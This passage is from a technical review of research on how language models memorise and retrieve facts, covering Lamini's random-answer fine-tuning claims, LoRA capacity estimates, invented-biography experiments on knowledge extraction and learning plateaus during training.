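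The main finding was that "LLMs easily fit random labels, while generalizing". The wording echoes Zhang and colleagues, but "generalizing" here means only that answers to unrelated questions stayed intact.

Li and colleagues' published evidence of memorisation is the training loss and one answer to a question from the training set. They did not test whether the model could give the same random answer to a reworded question, such as "When did Dave Aguilar climb the Golden Gate Bridge, and which tower was it?" They write that a good test set should cover the important facts without copying the training examples, but they report no results from such a set.

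### What the experiment implies about hallucinations

In discussing hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce, Li and colleagues argued that models have enough capacity to store large sets of exact facts, and that memorising key facts takes about 100 times more training steps than usual. They also argued that benchmarks such as MMLU can't be used to tell which models hallucinate. They proposed a method called memory tuning, which trains a model on selected facts until the loss on them is near zero, while leaving the loss on other text at its usual level.

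They also argued that missing, outdated or conflicting data can't be sufficient explanations for hallucinations, but this doesn't follow. The experiment suggests that enough training can make a model repeat a chosen answer. It doesn't explain why models make errors about facts that appeared once or never in their training data. One of their own examples suggests that missing data can be a sufficient explanation. They imagine a cheese dip called "Gouda Life" with a random product code, and note that a model could not have learned the code if it was absent from the training data. If the model gave a code anyway, the missing data would explain the error.

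By the standard of its training set, even the model that dated Aguilar's climb with a string of letters and digits was not hallucinating.

### How much of the adapter the answers could fill

The random answers contain a known amount of information, so it is possible to estimate how much of the adapter they would take up. A string of 32 characters, each drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits, holds

$$32\log_2 36 \approx 165 \text{ bits}.$$

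Random answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions would hold about 135,000 bits. The experiment used only a subset, so the true figure is lower.

The capacity depends on which matrices the adapter modifies, which Li and colleagues don't specify. Each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers has four attention matrices and three larger feed-forward matrices. The inputs and outputs of all seven add up to 81,920 per layer, and at rank 32 LoRA trains 32 weights for each, which gives

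$$32 \times 32 \times 81{,}920 \approx 83.9 \text{ million trained weights}.$$

Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 bits stored per trained weight on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in a run that was still improving when it ended. At that rate, the adapter could store about 168 million bits, and the random answers would fill less than a thousandth of that capacity.

Less favourable assumptions don't change the conclusion much. Some LoRA users adapt only the query and value attention matrices. Guo and Li measured just 0.17 bits per trained weight in their test with 13-digit numbers, and Tan and colleagues measured 0.53 for an attention-only adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

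| Matrices adapted at rank 32 | Trained weights | Bits per weight | Capacity in bits | Share filled by 817 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 83.9 million | 2.0 | 168 million | 0.08% |
| All seven | 83.9 million | 0.17 | 14.3 million | 0.95% |
| Query and value only | 13.6 million | 2.0 | 27.3 million | 0.5% |
| Query and value only | 13.6 million | 0.53 | 7.2 million | 1.9% |

At 2 bits per weight, the experiment's facts would fill less than 3% of even a rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices, so the near-zero loss after 100 epochs is unsurprising. The set was too small to test whether models can store large numbers of facts.

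### Why spare capacity and low loss don't guarantee recall

A LoRA adapter can fail to recall facts long before it reaches its storage capacity. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the phone numbers of invented people. They varied the adapter's rank from 2 to 1,024 and the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and counted an answer as correct only if every character matched. At each rank, recall held up until the training set reached a certain size and then dropped sharply. At lower ranks, the drop came with less data.

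The random numbers seem to contain far too few bits to fill the adapter, although Back and colleagues interpret this drop as the limit of its capacity. A random ten-digit number holds about 33 bits. If each entry takes about 27 tokens, the largest set has about 740 entries and 25,000 bits, which is about 0.2% of what a rank-2 adapter could store at 2 bits per weight.

Too little training seems a more likely explanation. Every run lasted 1,500 steps with eight examples per step, so each entry came up about 320 times in the smallest set but about 16 times in the largest. Runs with higher ranks did better with the same number of repetitions, which suggests that a higher rank speeds up learning as well as adding capacity.

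Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, provide more direct evidence from a similar phone-number test. With ordinary fine-tuning at rank 64, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 59.3% of the numbers exactly. When they concentrated training on tokens that the model still gave a probability below one half, an adapter of the same size reached 100%, so the adapter in the first run had enough capacity to store the numbers it missed.

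They also found runs in which the average loss was close to zero but the model got almost none of the text right. A model that always chooses its most probable token is certain to choose the correct one if that token's probability is above one half, meaning a loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The average loss can be close to zero even when a few tokens miss this threshold. During training, the model sees the correct preceding text at every position, but when it generates an answer, one wrong token changes the context for everything after it. In one set of tests on random text, a single position accounted for 28% of first errors.

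The loss therefore has to be extremely close to zero to guarantee exact recall. With an average loss of 0.01, up to 1.4% of tokens could have a probability below one half, since each of them adds at least 0.693 to the total loss. If each answer has 20 tokens, up to 29% of the answers could contain such a token. Li and colleagues don't report the final loss to this precision, or how many random strings the model reproduced exactly. It may well have reproduced nearly all of them after 100 epochs on a small set, but the curves alone aren't enough to establish that.

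### A billion facts in two billion weights

Li and colleagues claim that an 8-billion-parameter model with 2 billion added weights could memorise and recall at least a billion facts precisely. They reason that a model can represent any mapping from questions to facts if it has more weights than there are facts. They cite Zhang and colleagues for a similar claim.

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues doesn't imply this. It proves that suitable weights exist for one kind of two-layer network, but not that training would find them, and it assumes the weights are real numbers with unlimited precision. One such number could encode an encyclopaedia in its digits, but a weight stored in a computer has a fixed number of bits.

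The original 8 billion weights add no capacity, because training does not change them. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, the 2 billion trained weights can store 4 to 7.2 billion bits. For a billion facts, that is 4 to 7.2 bits each, enough to pick one answer out of 16 at the low end and about 150 at the high end. A birthday takes 8.5 bits, so even a billion birthdays would not fit.

The 32-character answers from the experiment take 165 bits each, so the added weights could hold about 24 to 44 million of them. Storing a billion would require roughly 46 to 83 billion weights. Better training could not close this gap, because even if each weight had 16 bits and all of them stored answers, the added weights would hold only 32 bits for each of a billion facts. The claim could be true for facts with very few possible answers, such as yes or no, but not for the kind of answer that Li and colleagues used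 to support it.

### The repeat with memory experts

The withdrawn curves come from a repeat of the experiment on Lamini's own architecture, a "mixture of memory experts", which attaches up to a million small adapters to a frozen language model. An attention mechanism compares each question with an index of the adapters and selects a few, for example 32. Training then changes only the selected adapters until the model has memorised the answer. Li and colleagues first train the selection mechanism, for example for one epoch, and then freeze it so that each question always gets the same adapters.

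They report that this model also reached near-zero loss on both true and random answers within 100 epochs, as quickly as ordinary Llama 3. They argue that it needs much less computation because most of the adapters don't change. However, *Getting the Facts Right*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that they never compared the cost with that of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B in the usual way. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, had invested in Lamini.)

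The saving in compute per step is probably modest. Training a whole network takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to make the prediction, two to carry the error back through the layers, and two to calculate the weight changes. Freezing the main network removes most of the last two, or about a third of the total, but ordinary LoRA does this too. Selecting 32 adapters out of a million avoids running the rest, but ordinary LoRA wouldn't have those extra adapters.

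The experts could help with storage if there were enough facts to fill an ordinary adapter. A million 32-character random answers hold about 165 million bits, close to the estimated capacity of one rank-32 adapter on all seven matrices. *Getting the Facts Right* describes a training set of over a million questions and answers, which would be about the right scale. A few hundred TruthfulQA questions are too few to show any benefit. The article also mentions 94.7% accuracy on questions about a database, compared with 50% for an unnamed model, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the experts contributed.

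Back and colleagues tested dividing facts among adapters. They compared one rank-32 adapter with eight rank-4 adapters on 64,000 tokens of phone-book data. Recall stayed high when they always activated the correct small adapter, but the single large adapter was given more than it could learn. They then gave each of 15 research papers its own adapter and chose between them by comparing the text of the question with the papers. Choosing adapters this way greatly reduced the quality of the answers, sometimes to below that of a single adapter trained on all the papers.

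Combining adapters did not fully solve the problem. Even when Back and colleagues merged only adapters that held relevant papers, answers got worse with each adapter they added, up to five. Lamini's design uses many adapters at once but trains them together, which might prevent this interference.

The lack of a test with reworded questions matters especially for Lamini's design, because the model selects adapters using a numerical representation of the question, and rewording changes that representation. A reworded question might therefore activate adapters that never stored the answer, even if the model reproduced it perfectly for the original wording.

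### The cost of 100 epochs

Li and colleagues estimate that removing hallucinations from a Llama 3 model with 400 billion parameters would take $3.43\times10^{24}$ operations. They equate this with about three months on 350,000 AMD MI300X chips running at 45% of their peak speed. These figures don't match. The chip's peak speed for this kind of arithmetic is about $1.3\times10^{15}$ operations per second, which gives

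$$\frac{3.43\times10^{24}}{350{,}000 \times 0.45 \times 1.3\times10^{15}} \approx 17{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or less than five hours.

Another figure in the paper gives a similar result without relying on the speed of the AMD chip. Training Llama 2 70B took 35 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, training it on 2 trillion tokens took about $8.4\times10^{23}$ operations. Li and colleagues give a number about four times as large, so 350,000 A100s would finish that many operations in less than a day.

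The mistake seems to be in the number of operations. They start from the Chinchilla recipe, which recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. For 400 billion weights, one epoch takes

$$6 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times (8\times10^{12}) \approx 1.9\times10^{25} \text{ operations},$$

and 100 epochs take $1.9\times10^{27}$. On the stated hardware this would last about three and a half months. Their electricity bill of \$68 million also fits a run of three months, whereas five hours would cost about \$150,000. A slip by a factor of 1,000 would explain most of the discrepancy.

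Even with the arithmetic corrected, the estimate is doubtful because it assumes the entire training text is repeated 100 times, when only the key facts need repeating. If those facts made up 0.1% of the text, repeating them 100 times would add only about 10% to the compute needed for a single epoch.

The 100 repetitions also seem to be unnecessary. Pletenev and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter, with about 1.8 million weights, on facts that Llama 3.1 8B had not known. After 10 epochs, the model correctly answered essentially all of the questions in a set of 500 and 98% of those in a set of 3,000. However, these were real facts, with answers that were easier to predict than random strings, and the researchers counted a response as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it. They also used a learning rate five times as high as Lamini's.

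In a closer comparison to random answers, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B with a few invented secrets among the training questions. One example was a user's eight-digit identifier, which contains 26.4 bits of information. The adapter had stored an average of 4.5 bits of each identifier after 3 exposures, 18.9 bits after 12, and 23.8 bits after 48. It had therefore stored most of the information after 12 exposures, though it would need more exposures to get every digit right.

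### No published rerun

Nobody, including Lamini, appears to have published a rerun of the experiment by December 2026. Li and colleagues' paper pointed to model weights on the sharing site Hugging Face, but a June 2026 copy of the site's page for the paper lists no linked models, datasets or demonstrations. The lack of links is weak evidence that nobody has reused the method, since people can do so without linking to the paper.

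The phone-book experiment by Back and colleagues is the closest independent counterpart to the Lamini experiment. Both attach arbitrary answers to questions and train a LoRA adapter on a model with 8 billion parameters. The phone-book experiment adds a strict score for exact recall and shows how performance varies with LoRA rank and the amount of data. But its test questions have the same wording as its training questions, so neither experiment shows whether the model learned a fact or a response to one particular sentence.

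No one seems to have run the Lamini experiment with shuffled true answers. Shuffling all of TruthfulQA would work poorly because many of its answers only make sense for one question. For example, "The victims were hanged" is not a plausible reply to a question about what cats drink. A researcher would have to shuffle answers among questions of the same type, such as those asking for a date or a place.

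The closest substitute is CounterFact, a set of plausible but false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", which Back and colleagues used alongside the phone book. Their adapters learned more of these statements as the rank increased. Unlike a random string, a plausible false answer competes with one the model has already learned. The usual CounterFact score counts a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else.

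## Invented biographies with reworded and shuffled sentences

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023, revised 2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and tested them with questions about those people. Unlike in the phone-book experiments, the test wording differed from the training wording. They found that a model can reproduce every biography almost perfectly and still fail to answer simple questions about the people. Whether models could answer the questions depended mostly on how varied the biographies were.

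### 100,000 people and six questions

Each of the 100,000 people has a unique full name and six attributes. A program independently draws the birth date from 67,200 possibilities, the birth city from 200, the university from 300, the field of study from 100 and the employer from 263. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is determined by the employer. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. She attended MIT, studied communications, and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

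Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and the program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya's employer appears in the sentence "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms." In the basic version of the dataset, each person has a single biography that never changes. The attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

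Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million weights from scratch on these biographies alone, going through the set about 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on six questions and their answers for each of half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

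Fine-tuning teaches the model what a question looks like and what kind of answer it needs. The model was trained on the biographies of the people in the test half, but not on questions about them, so its score on those questions measures how well it can extract facts from the biographies.

### Almost perfect recitation, 9.7% correct answers

By the end of pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered nearly all questions about the first half of the people, but only 9.7% of questions about the other half.

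Even 9.7% overstates what the model could extract. The model got 33% of birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. Answering "New York" for everyone's place of work would be right 13.7% of the time and add another 2.3 points. If the model did this, it averaged about 3% on the other four questions.

A larger model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Forgetting during fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the failure either, because LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, raised the score only slightly.

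### Five versions of the same life

Allen-Zhu and Li then repeated the experiment with varied biographies. They reworded a biography by drawing new templates for its six sentences, and shuffled it by reordering the sentences. The table also shows how often a simple classifier could predict the employer from the model's internal state before any attribute had appeared in the text.

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered (%) | Employer predicted early (%) |
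|---|---|---|
| One, same order for everyone | 9.7 | about 2 |
| One, in a random order that stays fixed | 4.4 | 21.4 |
| Five rewordings, same order | 41 | 5.5 |
| Five shuffles of the same sentences | 70 | 97.0 |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6 | 99.9 |

The number of training steps stayed the same, so with five biographies per person, each biography appeared in training only about a fifth as often. The gains therefore came from variety, not extra repetition. Shuffling helped more than rewording, even though the five shuffled biographies contained the same six sentences word for word. Adding French translations raised the score to about 40%.

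Zucchet and colleagues, who based their own experiments on this dataset, also found that random ordering was critical and that the model needed at least some variety in the templates.

### Where the model stores an employer

To find out why order matters so much, Allen-Zhu and Li used probing, which tests what information a model's internal state contains. They froze the pretrained model, except for a small adjustment to the layer that reads in the tokens, then fed it a biography and stopped just before each attribute. At each point, they trained a linear classifier on the model's last layer to predict the attributes still to come. If the classifier can predict Anya's employer when the model has read little more than her name, the model must have linked the employer to the name.

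When each person had a single biography that never changed, the classifier identified only about 2% of employers correctly until the text reached the sentence about the employer, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had stored the employer but needed the preceding sentences to retrieve it. In effect, it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta.

Next-token training doesn't favour linking a person's employer to their name over linking it to the attributes that precede it in the biography. There are 13.4 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so these two attributes alone uniquely identify more than 99% of the 100,000 people. When the model predicts the employer, the preceding attributes identify the person about as well as the name does, so a model that relies on them can reach the same loss as one that relies on the name. But a question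 contains only the name, so it lacks the attributes that the first model relies on.

This also explains why rewording alone helped less. New templates stop the model from relying on exact phrases, but the birth date, city and university still come before the employer in every version. With rewording alone, the classifier could predict only 5.5% of employers early. When the sentences are shuffled, only the name always comes before the employer. Repeating the full name in every sentence had a similar effect on storage. Combined with five rewordings in the usual order, it raised early prediction of the employer to 98.1%.

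A stricter version of the probe gave the model only a person's name. The classifier's accuracy in predicting the person's attributes closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy in answering questions.

In another variant of the dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences but kept them in pairs, so the birth date always came before the birth city. The classifier was much better at predicting the city once the date had appeared, although the two are unrelated. Even moderately varied text can therefore lead a model to link unrelated facts if they always appear in the same order.

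### Why one fixed shuffle makes things worse

A single fixed shuffle puts each person's sentences in a random order that stays the same throughout training. Every attribute appears in every position across the dataset, but the model sees only one order for each person, so it can still use the earlier sentences in a biography to predict the later ones.

The probing results are close to what we would expect if the model can retrieve a birth city only when it comes next in that person's biography, and the classifier otherwise guesses the most common city, which is right 2.5% of the time. Before the first attribute, the city comes next for one person in six, so the classifier should be right about 18.8% of the time. Its measured accuracy was 19.2%. Before the fifth, when two attributes remain, it should be right 51.3% of the time, and its measured accuracy was 53.3%.

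The fixed shuffle also removes the basic dataset's only advantage. When every biography starts with the birth date, only the name and a short phrase come before it, so the model ties the date to the name for everybody. This is probably why the model could answer a third of the birth-date questions. After a fixed shuffle, the attribute next to the name is a birth date for one person and an employer for another. No single question works for more than about a sixth of the people, and the model has no consistent rule to learn during fine-tuning.

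### How other people's data changes what is stored

A model can learn to answer questions about people in the basic dataset if its pretraining includes some of the questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li saved the questions about half of the people for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the other half. When they mixed those questions into pretraining instead, using the same biographies, it answered 86.6% correctly.

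Questions link each attribute directly to a name. The model seems to learn to make these links from the people it has questions about, then store facts about the other people in the same way. However, questions made up 80% of the training tokens, and performance was worse with a smaller share. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the process to studying for a test from past exam papers.

Varying the biographies of some people can also improve a model's answers about others. In a further experiment, the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Each of the original people still had only one biography, with its sentences in a fixed shuffled order. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

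The effect also appeared in less uniform text. When the language model Llama wrote the biographies, adding those of celebrities raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0% to 76.3%. The gain depended on how similar the added text was to the other people's biographies. It was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats, and the model still did poorly on the questions when text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebr ​ities' biographies.

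Whether a model can use a fact it has read in one wording depends partly on what else it has read. Counting how often a fact appears, and in how many wordings, therefore isn't enough to predict whether a model can answer questions about it.

### Comparing facts and looking them up in reverse

The model trained on five reworded, shuffled biographies per person got 96.6% of the questions right. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether it could also use the attributes in those biographies. For example, they gave each field of study an arbitrary rank from 0 to 99 and asked the model which of two people had studied the higher-ranked field.

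They fine-tuned the model on examples about up to 50,000 people and tested it on the others. In one version it answered immediately. In the other it first wrote out the relevant attributes ("Communications; Music") and then answered. These are the accuracies in per cent with the largest training set:

| Task | Guessing | Immediate answer | Attributes written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the person born in an even-numbered month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
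| Which of two people was born in the later month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Which of two fields of study ranks higher? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| How far apart are the two fields' ranks? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

When it answered immediately, the model needed examples about 10,000 people to classify months as odd or even with 76% accuracy, even though there are only 12 months. Practice at writing out the attributes did little to improve its immediate answers. The model could retrieve the attributes and could learn the ranking, but it could hardly do both before producing its first word. Writing the attributes out first lets it retrieve and compare them in separate steps.

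Some failures came from the order of the training text. The model could give a complete birth date but often not the year alone. The biographies always wrote dates as month, day, year, so the model had only produced the year after the month and day. This is the same problem as with employers, but within a single answer. Shuffling whole sentences doesn't fix it because the order within each date stays the same.

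Allen-Zhu and Li tested reverse lookup by giving the model all six attributes and asking only for the person's first name. Accuracy was near zero, even when they mixed such questions into pretraining. Shuffling the sentences didn't help, because the name still came before the attributes. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name.

They saw a similar asymmetry in GPT-4 at the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The biographies are better evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often those passages appeared in GPT-4's training data.

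### A proof for one-layer transformers

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, worked out mathematically how fine-tuning on some facts can make others accessible. Their model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Its input sentences consist of irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. The relation phrase is one of $R$ equivalent wordings, such as "was born in" or "hails from", and each frequently mentioned fact appears with $K$ of them.

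During pretraining, the model learns to predict the answer from the subject and the phrase together. A question contains the subject and a marker for the question format, but no phrase, so the model initially lacks part of the input it relies on. Fine-tuning makes the marker activate the internal features that the phrases activated during pretraining. Each fine-tuning example mainly does this for the phrases that appeared with its fact, so the examples together must cover enough of the $R$ phrases. The model can then answer questions about facts that were not in the fine-tuning examples.

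If fine-tuning covers $n$ frequent facts, and $n$ is at least some constant times $R$, the share of wrong answers on the remaining facts is at most

$$R\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\right).$$

With 50 phrases and 10,000 fine-tuning facts, the bound is 1.7% if each fact appeared in two wordings, but it exceeds 100%, and is therefore uninformative, if each appeared in only one. Xu and Chen also prove that when $nK/R$ is below a certain constant, the error rate can stay above a fixed level no matter how well the model has stored the facts.

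When GPT-2 was trained on real facts about films and their directors, its accuracy on unseen questions rose with both the number of wordings and the number of fine-tuning examples, as the theory predicts.

However, the proof doesn't account for the 9.7%. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on 50,000 people and used about 50 templates per attribute. With those numbers, the formula gives an error of at most 0.2%, even with one wording per fact, but the real model got over 90% of answers wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions don't hold for that model, but it suggests that a shortage of covered phrases was not the main problem there. The proof explains a benefit of rewording but doesn't cover the effect of sentence order, because each of its sentences contains only one fact and so leaves no earlier attributes for the model to use as a key.

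### How much variety is enough

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, simplified the problem further to vary one thing at a time. Their facts are 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens. Each of 10 templates generates random filler text with two slots for a pair. They varied how many templates each pair appeared in during training, while keeping total exposure to each pair and each template about the same. They then tested the model on pairs in templates where it had never seen them.

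When the slots moved from template to template, pairs that had appeared in only one or two templates mostly failed in new ones, and more training didn't help. Low variety caused only a small delay when the slots were always in the same place. In the biographies, by contrast, a fixed order hurt performance. The results probably differ because the filler here is random and each sequence holds one fact, so the model can't use anything before the answer in place of the pair's first token.

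High variety slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with intermediate variety recalled the most facts in new templates, and those with the highest variety caught up only later. More rewording therefore helps only if the training run is long enough.

Behnia and colleagues also showed that the low-variety models had the capacity for better recall than they reached in training. They took parts of a model trained on varied data, froze them, and trained the rest on low-variety data. Freezing only the layer that turns internal states into output tokens was not enough to restore recall, but freezing it together with either the layer that reads tokens in or the attention patterns improved recall considerably.

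### Larger models and ordinary text

A model with 124 million weights, trained only on templated biographies, differs greatly from a commercial language model. It has no other knowledge to draw on, and its training included no questions before fine-tuning. The celebrity experiment gives a specific reason to doubt that the 9.7% figure would hold for a model trained on the web, since web text describes many people in many wordings.

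Some of the effect persists in pretrained models. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama, Pythia and Qwen with 2.8 to 4 billion weights on facts about 10,000 invented people. Models trained on biographies and questions together scored more than 38 percentage points higher than models trained on one and then the other, although both stored the biographies well. After mixed training, a model's internal state when it read a fact was more often similar to its state when it was asked about that fact. For one attribute, 76% of cases passed the researchers' threshold for similarity, compared with 20% after separate training.

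They also tested how much of the biography the model needed. For the same attribute, a classifier given only the name and the phrase introducing the attribute did 81.6% as well as one given all the preceding text. After separate training, the figure was 47.8%. So even models already trained on web text tended to tie new facts to the surrounding sentences.

Sentence order matters in real text too. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia summaries of films from 2023, mixed with questions about some of them. The 7-billion-weight model memorised the summaries almost perfectly. For summaries without questions in the training data, it answered 40.9% of questions about the first sentence but only 6% to 12% of those about later sentences. Later sentences may contain harder facts, so the researchers also moved the same sentence to different positions,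 and accuracy fell the later it appeared. The 70-billion-weight version was more accurate at every position, but its accuracy also fell for later sentences.

Shuffling the sentences raised the 7-billion-weight model's average from 14.9% to 24.4%. Replacing some of the input tokens with random ones, which makes the preceding text a less reliable cue, raised it to 30.4%. Rewording the text with ChatGPT raised it to only 21.9%, perhaps because the rewordings mostly kept the original sentence order.

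But shuffling does not always help. On a set of medical documents it lowered accuracy from 8.9% to 5.6%, and in a test with 3,000 invented biographies it did worse than ordinary training. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model had not trained for long enough in the biography test, which would fit the slower learning that Behnia and colleagues measured. Saito's team also warns that shuffling can destroy the meaning of sentences that depend on each other, which is not a problem for biographies made of six independent statements.

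Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, found the same weakness when testing recall of text rather than facts. A pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million weights could recite memorised Wikipedia passages from the beginning, but when asked for a particular sentence by its number, it succeeded only 34.5% of the time, mostly with first sentences. Shuffling the sentences during training raised this to between 97% and 100%. Letting the model recite the whole passage first raised it to 98.5%, much as writing out the attributes helped in the comparison tasks.

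None of these experiments shows what happens when a person's attributes are related, as they usually are in life. Independent attributes keep a model from guessing one from another, but they may also understate the problem. In the biographies, only the work city depended on another attribute, and it was the hardest to extract after fine-tuning. The model had tied it to the employer instead of the person.

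## Training curves of models that learn invented facts from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li tested models after training. To find out when a model stores a fact, researchers have to test the model at many points during training, and fine-tuning a copy to answer questions at each point would take too much compute. Zucchet and colleagues instead measured the model's knowledge directly from its predictions on biographies.

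### Measuring knowledge at every step

In these biographies, each sentence gives the person's full name and the kind of attribute before the answer, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". Predicting "Statistics" is then much the same task as answering a question about his major, and a model that knows the fact can reach zero loss on that word. The researchers measure the loss only on the answers, adding it up over the tokens of each answer and averaging over the six attributes.

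Each attribute has 25 templates. For each person, 20 are used in training and 5 are kept for testing. The program picks the templates and sentence order again each time a person appears. In the default setting, a model with 44 million weights (not counting embeddings) trains for 16,000 steps, with 128 biographies per step, drawn from 64,000 people. Each person therefore appears about 32 times, and the model sees a given sentence about that person only once or twice.

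Zucchet and colleagues compare this loss with the no-knowledge baseline, which is the entropy of the answers. The program draws each person's major from 100 equally likely ones, so the baseline for majors is

$$\ln 100 \approx 4.61.$$

The baseline is higher for attributes with more possible values. It is 5.30 for the 200 universities and 6.21 for the 500 companies, and it averages about 6.8 over all six attributes.

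A loss of 2.30 on majors would show that the model has stored something about individuals, but not what it has stored. It might have narrowed each person's major down to ten equally likely candidates, since $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Or it might predict the correct major with certainty for half the people and assign equal probability to every major for the rest. Accuracy distinguishes the two cases, because it would be about 10% in the first and 50% in the second. Zucchet and colleagues therefore track accuracy too, and count an answer as correct only if every token is right.

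### Three phases

The attribute loss went through three phases. It first fell very quickly to the no-knowledge baseline as the model learned how often each answer occurs. It then stayed there, with accuracy close to zero, in a plateau that could last for a large part of training. Finally, the loss dropped below the baseline and accuracy rose as the model linked particular people to their attributes.

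The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the plateau ended after about the same number of biographies per person regardless of population size. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the plateau. The first, which fits this result, is that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The second is that training gets stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in every direction.

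The three phases appeared at all the learning rates, batch sizes and weight-decay settings tested, and in models with up to 400 million weights. They also appeared in a recurrent network, which has no attention layers. The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on the size of the model.

### What changes during the plateau

Although the loss barely moves during the plateau, the model is changing internally. Attention layers determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. Earlier studies suggest that transformers recall facts in three steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token, feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has stored under that name, and a late attention layer moves the relevant attribute to the position where the model has to produce the answer.

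Zucchet and colleagues argue that learning is slow until this route exists. When the model gets an answer wrong, the correction travels back through the attention layers to the tokens the model was attending to. If most of those tokens are irrelevant, little of the correction reaches the name.

They tested this by transplanting attention patterns. They trained a reference model and saved copies at several points during training. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but made it use the attention patterns that a saved copy produced on the same text. If the plateau is the time a model takes to build the route, a model given a finished route should skip the plateau.

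The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. It learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau than with earlier ones, except that patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model was still learning which answers go with which kind of attribute, so it attended to words such as "degree" and paid less attention to the name. Its attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau.

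The transplant is good evidence that attention patterns cause the delay, because it changes only those patterns. The evidence for the three-step route is weaker, since it comes from observing where the model attends. The part that gathers the name also formed within a few hundred steps, so it can't account for most of the plateau. Since the recurrent network had a plateau too, the bottleneck is probably moving information from the name to the answer, whether through attention or some other mechanism.

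### Showing some people more often

If the plateau ends once the model has seen enough biographies of the same people, showing some people's biographies more often should shorten it. Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and drew the person at rank $i$ with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. Everyone is equally common when $\alpha = 0$, but when $\alpha = 0.7$ and there are 64,000 people, the most common person comes up about 2,300 times as often as the rarest.

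The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Higher values lengthened it, probably because the model overfitted to a few people. But unequal exposure slows learning after the plateau, because most of the remaining loss comes from people the model rarely sees. The exposure that best balanced these effects was more unequal when the population was larger or the training run shorter.

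Changing the mix during training avoids the compromise. The researchers trained first on a subset of the people, to get through the plateau quickly, and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the model reached 94.9% accuracy. To check that this result didn't come just from having fewer people to learn, they trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It reached 97.7% accuracy on their attributes, equivalent to only 63.3% across all 128,000 people.

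An experiment on comparisons seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million weights on ordinary text plus a small share of sentences comparing, for example, the areas of two countries. At first the models chose whichever country they had seen more often. Then they favoured a country for its position in the question, such as the one named first, and later they chose the correct one. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the models learned the task sooner.

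The two results are probably compatible. Larger countries tend to appear more often in text, so Chan and colleagues' models could often answer correctly by using frequency, whereas a person's frequency in the biographies doesn't help predict their major. Chan and colleagues also used only 215 countries and territories, too few to produce the long plateau seen with 128,000 people. They found the same order of phases in the fully open OLMo-2 models, which have up to 32 billion weights and were trained without added comparison sentences. Some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes.

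### Training loss and the gap to new wording

The training loss falls whether a model is learning facts or memorising sentences. With 100 equally likely majors, three idealised models would have these losses:

| What the model has stored | Training wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Only which majors occur | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| The training sentences | 0 | 4.61 or more |
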